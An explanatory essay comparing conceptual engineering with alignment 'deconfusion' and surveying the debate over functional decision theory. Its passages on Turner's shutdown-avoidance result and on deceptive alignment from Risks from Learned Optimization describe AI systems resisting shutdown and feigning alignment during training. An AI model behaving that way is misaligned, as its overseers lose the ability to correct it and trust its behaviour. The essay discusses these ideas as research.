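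One explanation of how this works is that a revised concept keeps the old topic if it does the same job. Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. If he was right, a philosopher could overrule some ordinary judgments about Gettier's cases and still be discussing knowledge, as long as her concept picked out good informants at least as well. In Amie Thomasson's method, a philosopher asks what a concept has done for people and what they want it to do now, and then redesigns it. Thomasson notes that Carnap and Strawson had different jobs in mind.

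Deutsch replies that the purpose of a word such as "knowledge" may simply be to let people talk about knowledge. If so, appealing to the word's function does not help anyone decide whether the topic has changed. Craig's proposal is more informative, but it is a disputable hypothesis about why people have the concept.

A concept may also have several functions. Marriage has regulated inheritance and given couples legal rights, and opponents of same-sex marriage often say that its purpose is to raise children with their biological parents. Each side of that debate can claim to be preserving what marriage is for. Haslanger's case is harder, because if the ordinary concept of woman helps to keep women subordinate, a feminist would not want to preserve that function. She has to argue that some other function is worth keeping, which is a moral argument and not just a description of how people use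 the word.

### A LessWrong writer against Chalmers

Many readers of LessWrong first met these ideas in *Conceptual Engineering*, a 2020 essay by suspended reason, who also interviewed Jon Livengood. The essay presents the field as a way out of 2,500 years of bad philosophical habits, above all the search for necessary and sufficient conditions, and accuses Chalmers of reviving those habits.

The author argues that a concept groups together whatever a community finds it useful to treat alike, and uses soil as an example. Gardeners distinguish clay soil from sandy soil because the two drain differently, while artists who work with earth care about its colour. If clay were always dark and sand always light, both groups could use the same two words without noticing that they meant different things. They would disagree only when somebody brought them a pale clay. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher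 in Chalmers's audience, had pointed out that there is no word for murders committed on a Tuesday. The author answered that such a word would have no use, whereas "genocide" helped people hold leaders responsible for a distinct and terrible crime.

The essay's main complaint about Chalmers is that he began with dictionary definitions of "engineering", whereas an engineer would have begun with the problem. If philosophers had named the field "conceptual revision", he would have found different definitions and described the field differently, although it would have faced the same problems.

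The essay also attacks his use of "belief". In 1998 Chalmers and Andy Clark described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes addresses in a notebook, and argued that he believes what is in the notebook even when he isn't looking at it. Chalmers later said that they could have introduced the term "e-belief" for such cases, "but what fun would that have been?" In suspended reason's view, using "belief" instead was a bid for attention that made the word more confusing for everyone else. The essay recommends dividing a concept and naming the parts, as Yudkowsky did with "epistemic" and "instrumental" rationality, instead of declaring that one part is what the word really means.

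This criticism is partly unfair. Chalmers treated the dictionary definition as a first pass and said that what a thing should be matters more than what it is. He and Clark thought that "belief" already covered Otto, so they did not see themselves as giving it a new meaning. He also prefers to keep several concepts for several roles, which is very close to the essay's advice to divide them. The complaint about "fun" is stronger, because Chalmers himself says that multiple meanings cause confusion in theoretical work.

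One commenter was still unsure what conceptual engineering was after reading the essay and had hoped for a brief definition. The author replied that Chalmers's definition would do as a broad description, and that it was a mistake to start with a dictionary when faced with an intellectual problem. Another commenter, Crotchety_Crank, called the essay's history a caricature and quoted Aristotle's warning not to demand more precision than a subject allows. Crotchety_Crank also predicted that people who set out to replace philosophy's confused terms would only add another set of terms to the existing ones.

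### Deconfusion with an application in mind

In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) described deconfusion as dissolving a confusion by reducing the confusing topic to ideas that people understand better, with an application in mind. He offered this as a useful perspective that was not yet well enough established to serve as a definition.

The application is the reason for doing the deconfusion. Somebody may need a component for an alignment proposal, or the researcher may simply be curious. Shimi expected theorists to dislike the word "application", since they are tired of inventing practical uses for their research, but he was not asking for a practical use. He wanted to make the reason explicit because it helps the researcher decide what to look for. The aim is to find the version of an intuition that helps with the application, not the essence of the concept.

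Shimi started from Soares's phrase about "accidentally" talking nonsense and gave several examples of what confusion can look like:

- People say one thing about a topic and later say the opposite.
- They have so many different intuitions about it that they cannot find a common core.
- They slide between meanings of a word without noticing.
- Their intuitions cover only a small fraction of the cases.
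- They disagree and never find the point on which the disagreement turns.
- Their words seem to divide up the subject in the wrong way.

A student who has not yet read a good textbook is confused in a different sense, because the understanding she needs already exists. Shimi therefore excluded most teaching and popular explanation from deconfusion. Soares's main example is a boy who stopped being confused about infinity by learning what Cantor had already worked out. This fits awkwardly with Shimi's account, on which the deconfusion was Cantor's work.

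Deconfusion produces a *handle*, an explanation of the confusing concept in clearer terms. A handle may be a formal definition, a computer model, a list of examples or a story. Shimi's examples include Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes how alignment might go wrong.

Turner modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. He defined the power of a state, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. Suppose also that the value of each final state is drawn independently at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Shutdown is then worth 1/2 on average, while the better of the other two states is worth 2/3. Reaching the best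 of the three states requires staying on two times out of three. So for most goals drawn this way, an agent that chooses optimally will avoid shutdown, even though power is not part of any goal. This result does not show whether trained systems resemble such an agent.

When researchers lack the clearer terms that a handle needs, they sometimes have to build a *language*, a set of concepts for building handles. Or they may notice that another field already has the right language, and make a *translation* into it. One of Shimi's examples is Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which connected electrical circuits with the algebra of "and" and "or". Two switches in a row let current through only if both are closed, and two switches side by side let it through if either is. A circuit for "(A and B) or (A and C)" appears to need four switches. In the algebra, this is equivalent to "A and (B or C)",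 so three are enough.

Reduction may be too narrow a description of how people get clear about things. Modern geometers leave "point" and "line" undefined instead of explaining them in simpler terms, and state axioms that relate the two, such as that exactly one line passes through any two points. Shimi could count this as building a language, but he also thought that languages rest on lower-level ones, and the only language beneath the axioms is logic.

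Shimi also didn't count all good research as deconfusion. When Steven Byrnes asked in a comment for examples of alignment work that wasn't deconfusion, Shimi named proposed solutions, such as training AI systems by having them debate each other, and most work on problems that somebody has already stated clearly.

### A language for what training might produce

Shimi's most useful example of a language comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. They wanted to discuss Soares's worry that training might produce a system with goals of its own. This was hard to do when "optimization" could refer either to the training or to what the trained system does. They separated the two with four terms:

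- The *base optimizer* is the training process, which adjusts a system to improve its score.
- The *base objective* is whatever that score measures.
- A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained system that itself searches among possible actions or plans for those that do best by some goal represented inside it.
- The *mesa-objective* is that goal.

"Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "inside" and is used here as the opposite of "meta". Hubinger's group used these terms to split the alignment problem into *outer alignment*, which is choosing a base objective that matches what the developers want, and *inner alignment*, which is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

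One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its developers want a clean floor and score it on that, but in training it acquires the goal of collecting dust. While the dust is on the floor, nobody can see the difference. Then the robot finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the score was right and the robot's goal did not match it. If the developers had scored the robot on how much dust it collected, it might have done the same thing, but the failure would have been one of outer alignment. They would then need a better score, which wouldn't have helped the first robot.

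Shimi's rule of thumb is that people can use a handle directly in the application but use a language to clarify something else first. The four terms fit his description of a language. Hubinger's group used them, for instance, to define *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves as the base objective requires during training because it expects its developers to change it otherwise. Shimi called the paper's deconfusion of inner alignment partial, which seems fair. The definition of a mesa-optimizer relies on "search" and on a goal "represented inside" a system, and it is often hard to tell whether a neural network contains either.

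### "Mesa-optimizer" and "alignment" as engineered concepts

Researchers had discussed much the same concept under the name "optimization daemons" before Hubinger's group defined it more carefully and gave it a new, less sinister name, "mesa-optimizer". In Chalmers's terms, the work falls between making a new concept and repairing an existing one.

How good the concept of a "mesa-optimizer" is depends on what researchers want from it. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. They called this "goal misgeneralization", a term they could apply by watching the agent's behaviour, without knowing whether it searched among plans. The behavioural concept is easier to use for predicting failures of this kind. But somebody who fears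 that a system may plan to deceive its developers needs to know what goes on inside it, and "mesa-optimizer" was designed for that question, so researchers have good reason to keep both terms.

The new word also came to have more than one meaning. While reading a sequence of numbers, certain neural networks seem to fit a small statistical model to the numbers so far and use it to predict the next. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues called this "mesa-optimization". It is optimization inside a trained system, but it involves no plans about the world. The ambiguity that John Maxwell had complained about in "optimization" came back, perhaps because the new word still contained the old one.

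Researchers gave the ordinary word "alignment" a technical meaning, but they have never fully agreed on what that meaning is. Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Yudkowsky had used the term more broadly for the problem of building advanced AI whose use leads to good outcomes. If a system that is trying to help a farmer misreads a label and poisons her crop, it is still aligned in Christiano's sense, but Yudkowsky's problem remains unsolved. A system that faithfully helps a dictator is also aligned with him in Christiano's sense, though the outcome may be dreadful. AI companies often call a chatbot aligned if it follows their rules, for example by refusing to explain how to make a bomb. A chatbot could follow every such rule and still be pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

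People need the word "alignment" for different purposes, so asking what it is for does not select one of these meanings. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of what a system is trying to do from the problem of making it competent, so that researchers could concentrate on the first, and his narrow concept is good for that. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a system also has to care about the poisoned crop, so it needs a broader one. Researchers have partly solved the problem by calling Christiano's sense "intent alignment", just as the philosopher Ned Block separated "access consciousness" from other things that people mean by "consciousness". But people still use "alignment" on its own, and whoever determines its meaning has some influence over which work people count as alignment research. For similar reasons, philosophers have begun to ask what "AI safety" should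 mean.

On Shimi's account, the researcher and the government have different applications, so each may need a different handle, and neither has to be mistaken. But they will still misunderstand each other if both keep saying "alignment" without a prefix. To prevent this, somebody has to persuade them to change how they talk, which Chalmers considers the hardest part of conceptual engineering.

### Where the two methods coincide and where they differ

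Shimi granted that conceptual engineering is "pretty close to handle-building". He gave four reasons for not using its name:

1. He did not regard building languages or making translations as part of conceptual engineering.
2. "Engineering" sounds wrong for some of the work, such as writing stories about how alignment might fail.
3. Some alignment researchers already used "deconfusion" in roughly his sense.
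4. Philosophers had written and argued so much about conceptual engineering that the name came with baggage, whereas for deconfusion people cited only Soares's post.

Only the first reason points to a difference between the methods, and it is only partly right. Carnap spent much of his career constructing languages, and Chalmers's broad definition covers four related terms that one group designed together. Translation is a better example of a difference. Shannon discovered that two existing bodies of ideas matched, so he didn't need to design a new concept of "and" or of a switch. The other three reasons concern the choice of a name. Shimi avoided "conceptual engineering" because it already had a literature, and Chalmers, who wanted the name for his broad conception because of its prestige, thinks practical reasons of this kind should guide such choices.

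| | Conceptual engineering | Deconfusion in Shimi's account |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A concept that does its job badly, or a job that no existing concept does | A confusion, and a reason for wanting to clear it up |
| What counts as data | How people use a concept, and what happens when they do | Intuitions and examples that bear on the application |
| What it produces | A new or revised concept and a word for it | A handle, or a language or translation that helps to make one |
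| What counts as success | The concept serves its purpose and, if the aim is social, people adopt it | The handle fits the initial intuitions and helps with the application |
| Changing what others mean by a word | Often part of the aim | Not required |

The methods are most alike when a researcher revises a vague concept for a theoretical purpose. Shimi judged a handle by its accuracy and usefulness, which are close to Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness. Turner's definition of power would succeed or fail for much the same reasons under either method.

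Conceptual engineering can begin without a confusion, whereas deconfusion, as Shimi describes it, requires one. Fricker's "epistemic injustice" drew attention to something that people had overlooked, and they need not have been confused beforehand, though lacking words for something might count as a confusion. Haslanger's readers could have had a clear concept of woman and still have had a reason to change it, if using that concept helped to keep an injustice in place.

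The two methods also need different amounts of agreement from other people to achieve their aims. A handle can succeed if it helps one researcher with one problem, even if nobody else adopts it. Haslanger needs wider adoption, because a concept helps to fight injustice only if enough people think with it. People who understand her definition may still refuse to use it because they reject her purpose. Shimi accepts any application, so his account gives a researcher no way to argue with someone who understands a concept but objects to its purpose.

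## What philosophers said about MIRI's decision theory

Philosophers have examined functional decision theory more closely than any other result on Soares's list. It differs from older accounts of rational choice mainly when someone has predicted what an agent will do, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two theories that philosophers usually defend. Soares and Levinstein (2017) argued for it with further examples in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a version of which appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

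### One box or two

Most of the debate goes back to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent must choose between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if the predictor expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if the predictor expected her to take both.

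All three theories define the value of an act as the sum of the values of its outcomes in each possible state of the world, each multiplied by a probability. They use different probabilities because they differ on what to hold fixed when supposing that the agent does the act.

- *Evidential decision theorists* treat the act as a piece of news. They hold fixed only what the agent already knows, and use P(s | a), the probability of state s given that she does a.
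- *Causal decision theorists* hold fixed everything the act does not cause, including the past. They use P(s | do(act = a)), where "do" means setting the act to a and recalculating, as in Halpern and Pearl's equations.
- *Functional decision theorists* regard the agent as carrying out a decision procedure, a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and gives an act. They hold fixed everything that does not depend on what this function gives, and use P(s | do(procedure = a)).

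On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

and taking both is worth

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An evidential theorist therefore takes one box. With these sums of money, they would do so as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A causal theorist replies that the money is already in box B or it isn't. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't change this, because it describes a correlation between the act and the prediction, and the act does not cause the prediction.

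A functional theorist takes one box, and gets the same figures as the evidential theorist for a different reason. To be right so often, the predictor must have something like a working model of the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the procedure and the model to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone wondering what 6288 + 1048 comes to would expect both to give the same answer. Likewise, when the agent imagines her procedure giving "both boxes", she has to imagine the model giving it too, and the predictor therefore leaving the box empty.

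### The case for the functional theory

Yudkowsky and Soares pair Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, because on Newcomb's problem alone the functional theory would add little to the evidential one. The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking should smoke, since abstaining will not remove the lesion. On the standard account, an evidential theorist abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her health. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion does not contain a model of her decision procedure. She therefore gets the better result in both problems, while causal and evidential theorists each get it in only one.

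Causal theorists have long said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that taking one box is as foolish as giving up smoking to avoid the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems differ by the causal theorist's own standards, because she would treat them differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, since this makes her much more likely to get the million. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before any cancer develops, since this does nothing for her health.

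Some defenders of evidential theory deny that they would abstain from smoking. They say that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news and learns nothing more by lighting the cigarette. Soares and Levinstein avoid this reply with a different case. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. The predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

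When the letter arrives, an evidential theorist pays, because if she pays, she can be confident that she has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has them. Suppose one house in ten has termites. Owners who would pay lose an average of $100,000 each to termites and another $900 to the letter writer, while owners who would refuse lose only the $100,000. Refusers get the letter when they have termites and payers get it when they don't, but the number of infested houses is the same either way.

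Soares and Levinstein argue against causal decision theory with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, and he perfectly predicts where she will choose to go. She values her life at $1,000 and can travel free. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, and use it to pick the city. The coin gives her an even chance of living, so buying it is worth $499. Without it she is certain to die. But if she follows causal decision theory, she treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city must seem to offer her an even chance of living or better. Going there seems worth at least $500, so she doesn't buy the coin, and she dies.

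Soares and Levinstein found it hard to believe that even trenchant defenders of causal theory would refuse the coin. They allowed that some version of the theory might tell the traveller to buy it, so they added a case meant to count against every standard version. In this case she can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 to her because she gets to talk to the gods. For any fixed location of Death, she would be better off in at least one of Damascus and Aleppo than on the mountain. A causal theorist therefore stays off the mountain and gets nothing, while a functional theorist climbs it and gets the $500.

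These are arguments from case judgments, as in conceptual analysis, and the cases are well chosen. But both papers leave a central part of the theory unspecified. If an agent's procedure gives "one box", then "the procedure gives two boxes" is a false statement of mathematics, and the theory requires her to work out what would happen if it were true. Soares and Levinstein wrote that nobody yet had a full theory of such suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together, though they thought the right suppositions were clear in all the cases they discussed.

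### A referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He recommended that they revise it heavily and resubmit it, but it had already been revised once and the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published an edited version of his report and explained why he thought the theory was wrong as well as badly presented.

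Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

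The LessWrong user dxu replied that the person in the story might not be real, because the blackmailer has to imagine how that person would respond, and the version who refuses is probably the imagined one. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also disputed the claim that functional agents do better. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Whatever you see in them, you leave with $1,000 more if you take both, so among people who see the same thing, causal theorists do better. Functional agents do better only if we also count that they see a million more often. Schwarz agreed that this comparison makes sense. An engineer would make it if she wanted to build an agent that gets the most out of its whole life. But he thought that it left open which choice is rational, and that even the engineer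 might not build a functional agent, because somebody could be waiting to punish such agents.

Schwarz would rather build a causal agent who cares about different things. If a blackmail victim is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in, causal decision theory tells her to refuse. Changing what the agent cares about also works for two clones who are under arrest and cannot communicate. If both stay silent, they get one year each. If both confess, they get five years each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal theorist confesses. One who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own looks at the total instead. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way.

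Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought this hardly mattered because the situation practically never arises. That may be true for people, but a commenter on a later critique, who worked at MIRI and had edited the Damascus paper, pointed out that developers will be able to put AI systems in such situations, since they can run a program in advance to see what it does. How much Newcomb's problem matters therefore depends on whether the theory is meant for people or for AI systems.

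Other objections concern the gap that Soares and Levinstein acknowledged. Mathematicians often refute a claim by supposing it is true and deriving a contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime number. Anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz wrote that if an agent reasons this way about what would happen if her procedure gave a different answer, she can conclude that box B would contain a million, that it would be empty, and that it would contain a round square.

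He also objected to the claim that somebody looking at an empty box *would* find a million in it if she took it, because in ordinary English she would get an empty box. In a friendlier suggestion than most of his report, he advised dropping all such claims and stating the theory directly in terms of what its procedure recommends. This would turn a doubtful analysis of the word "would" into something more like an explication.

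### The bomb

The moral philosopher William MacAskill gave a longer critique in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He wanted to explain why many people on LessWrong took the theory seriously when academic decision theorists did not. His best-known case, Bomb, is a harsher version of Schwarz's.

You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which you would take. It put a bomb in the left box if it predicted you would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing there. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. According to a note, it predicted you would take the right box, which is why the left one contains a bomb. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict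 your actions again.

MacAskill takes Right, as causal and evidential theorists do. A functional theorist takes Left. She reasons that if her procedure gives "Left" now, it almost certainly gave "Left" in the simulation too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. By her calculation, Left is better as long as burning to death is less bad than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars, which is $100 divided by the error rate. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill proposed a principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, that he thought any decision theory should respect. It says that someone who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the one with the best result.

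Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, denied that the recommendation was bizarre. In the story, people who would take Left have only a one in a trillion trillion chance of meeting a bomb. Complaining about the exception is like taking an excellent bet, losing, and then calling the bet irrational because of how the dice fell. Demski would judge a choice by the probabilities given in the problem, before the agent sees anything.

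The comparison with gambling is incomplete because a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, while MacAskill's agent can still walk away. The commenter from MIRI had an example that deals with this better. A good predictor offers you a coin toss. If you win you get $2, and if you lose you owe $1, but the predictor pays only people who would pay if they lost. Suppose you lose. You know exactly what each act leads to, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep your dollar. But then the predictor would never have paid you if you had won. People who follow the principle make nothing from such offers, while people who pay make 50 cents a toss on average.

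This shows that following the principle can turn out badly, but not that the result is bad enough to reject the principle, and someone may think it right to pay a lost bet but still refuse to burn. Another commenter, who shared Demski's general approach, thought that a version of Bomb is a good objection to it, at least for human beings. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb too, so that you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you care only about yourself, you may take Right, because the simulation will end whatever you choose, while the real person will burn if she takes Left. Demski's approach doesn't allow this kind of selfishness, since it values whole histories of the world and not what happens to "me". The commenter saw no reason to give an AI system such selfish values, and so had no objection to the approach as an account of how AI should decide.

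### Which algorithm a calculator runs

MacAskill's other objections challenge the idea that a prediction depends on the agent's procedure. A predictor often doesn't need to model that procedure. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and guess from the agent's nationality. On the natural reading of the theory, the prediction is then merely correlated with the choice, as the lesion is, so a functional theorist takes both boxes. MacAskill thought this undermined the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction. Several commenters were happy to take both boxes in this version. Taking one box doesn't change an English agent's nationality, so the predictor will not have left her a million.

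MacAskill also considered cases in between, in which a process changes by tiny steps from a lesion into a predictor. At some point, he wrote, a functional theorist must suddenly switch from taking two boxes to taking one. His critics answered that decisions often switch suddenly. If one hotel's price slowly rises, a traveller will at some point prefer the other. But at that point she is nearly indifferent between the two, whereas a functional theorist might go from seeing no link between her choice and the million to seeing a strong one. The critics' reply works if the link can grow gradually, and explaining how it could would require the theory of similarity that Soares and Levinstein left for later.

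The deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical thing is running. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and vice versa. If "−" marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If "−" marks positive numbers there, both calculators run the same algorithm. In MacAskill's view, there are only two physical processes, which people can interpret in different ways. So in Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor ran *your* algorithm, and therefore whether you should take one box, would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

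One commenter replied that it is enough for the two calculators to match symbol for symbol. If you say "two boxes" and your simulation says "deux boîtes", you can still treat the outputs as the same, because that match is the one that affects the payout. This answers the objection about the minus signs, but MacAskill had added that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's procedure, she would have to suppose the economy changed along with her choice.

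Demski agreed that a good account must rule this out and that nobody had one. He thought he needed facts about algorithms anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering, if suffering depends on what a brain computes. He said the lack of a theory of impossible suppositions would be damning if any other approach could avoid the problem. He argued that causal theorists could not avoid it, because physics is mathematics, so supposing that somebody had acted differently also means supposing a mathematical falsehood. A commenter pointed out that physicists have a well-defined way to ask what would happen if a system were suddenly in another state, and Demski withdrew the argument in that form. He wrote that logical induction helps with part of the problem but had so far yielded only evidential suppositions.

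He also said that MIRI had meant "functional decision theory" as an umbrella term and had left it vague partly on purpose. Carnap required an explicatum to be exact, so by his standard the critics were examining only a plan for one. Demski preferred to defend *updateless decision theory*, an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, because he could say exactly what success means for it in simple cases. The agent chooses a policy that states what to do after each possible observation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value before she observes anything.

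MacAskill had objected that this seems to forbid learning. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both and found you prefer hummus, you would still have to order avocado. Demski answered that "order whichever I turn out to like" is itself a policy and, judged in advance, is better than "order avocado regardless". His rule differs from the usual one (learn first, then choose) only when someone else's prediction depends on the policy.

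### Two questions about one choice

MacAskill suspected that the two sides were answering different questions. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which determines what counts as success, from a *decision procedure*, which one should follow to succeed. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose to one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill read causal and evidential decision theory as criteria for judging acts. Most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about agents getting more utility by following functional decision theory concerns which decision procedure is best to have.

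He proposed judging both by their effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect, while the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, if other people can tell which sort you are. He thought this captured what was attractive in the functional theory. The best decision procedure depends on the world, since nobody should want a child to be a functional agent where people burn functional agents at the stake. Even in an AI system, the best procedure would be a messy collection of shortcuts, unlike any of the three theories. Simulations can answer part of the question of which procedure is best. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, made functional agents compete against agents who follow other theories, but the winner depends on which games the programmer has them play.

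We can test whether the dispute is verbal by forbidding the word "rational", as Yudkowsky and Chalmers both recommend. Much of the disagreement then goes away. Both sides can accept that an agent who sees the bomb and takes Left will burn, and that a disposition to take Left is the better bet before the prediction. Schwarz similarly said that selfish agents often do better on average across a population if they follow functional decision theory. English speakers use "rational" both when they judge an act and when they judge a disposition.

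There are two concepts in this dispute, but there is also a real disagreement about which of them should guide an agent who can see the bomb. Soares and Levinstein insist that their theory, like the other two, tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. They tell her to take Left and MacAskill tells her to take Right, and both can say this without using the word "rational". One commenter on MacAskill's post compared the dispute to the one about the falling tree, and thought people should stop asking which concept is the real one once each has its own mathematical definition. But distinguishing vibrations from hearing leaves nothing to decide about the tree, while the agent still has to take one of the boxes after both concepts are defined.

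An engineer can avoid that disagreement. She designs the agent before anybody makes a prediction, so causal theorists and functional theorists should both tell her to judge her design by how it will do from then on. If the purpose of MIRI's research was to understand how to design AI systems, its researchers could have asked only which design would do best, and had less reason to quarrel with philosophers. Demski did not want to separate that question from the question of which acts are best. He holds that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should choose the best acts. It seemed to him that a causal theorist who would build a functional agent and then call its choices irrational has a theory that does not endorse itself.

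Both sides were still arguing about these cases in 2025 and 2026. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory's answers by appealing to the dependence between agent and predictor, which MacAskill had questioned. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog post by a critic with some sympathy for the LessWrong community, complains that its members often make philosophical errors, above all about decision theory. The title of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) makes a more conciliatory proposal. The new name might help readers see that the theory is about which commitments to have, but someone who sees a bomb and has made no commitment would still need to know what to do.

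### Whether case judgments can settle it

Nozick noticed in 1969 that almost everyone he asked about Newcomb's problem found the answer obvious. They divided about evenly, and each half thought the other was being silly, as a review of *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recalls.

Later attempts to count opinions gave very different results. Of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in 1974, 483 would have taken one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments with a version in which a machine predicts whether a game show guest will refuse $1,000. Refusing the money corresponds to taking one box, and 84 of 99 people refused it in the first experiment but only 31 of 92 in the second.

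The experimenters had made three changes. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information before the show, they asked participants to work out what they would win if the machine was wrong as well as if it was right, and they recruited from a different website. They suspected that the extra questions mattered most, because these drew attention to the fact that the money is already either there or not. On this view, many people who take one box are treating their choice as though it caused the prediction. Both experiments excluded more than two thirds of participants, often for failing comprehension or attention checks, so neither figure is a good guide to what the general public would choose. But a judgment that changes this much with the presentation is weak evidence for any theory.

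Philosophers have had more time to think about the problem. In the PhilPapers survey of 2020, 31% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. The LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives separate figures for specialists:

| Respondents | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

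The specialists' preference for two boxes may reflect their expertise, since they know the arguments best. It may also reflect who goes into the field and who teaches them. The group is also small, at 48 people. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey, did not claim in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that its results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth. They also did not ask whether respondents who chose one box were answering a question about what to do or about what kind of agent to be, so some of the 31% and some of the 39% may not disagree.

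## Agent, belief and AI safety as concepts worked on by both traditions

People who study AI systems often can't assume that somebody is making a choice, as everyone did in the dispute over the bomb. A system may consist of several parts that train one another, and it may be unclear which of them, if any, is choosing anything. Alignment researchers therefore need a clearer concept of an agent, which philosophers have also long discussed. Both groups have also worked on what it would take for a language model to believe something, and on what "AI safety" should mean.

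### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each possible observation. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

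Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left with probability 10%. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time. After enough trials, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if she leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. If she makes both changes, it should go right as before.

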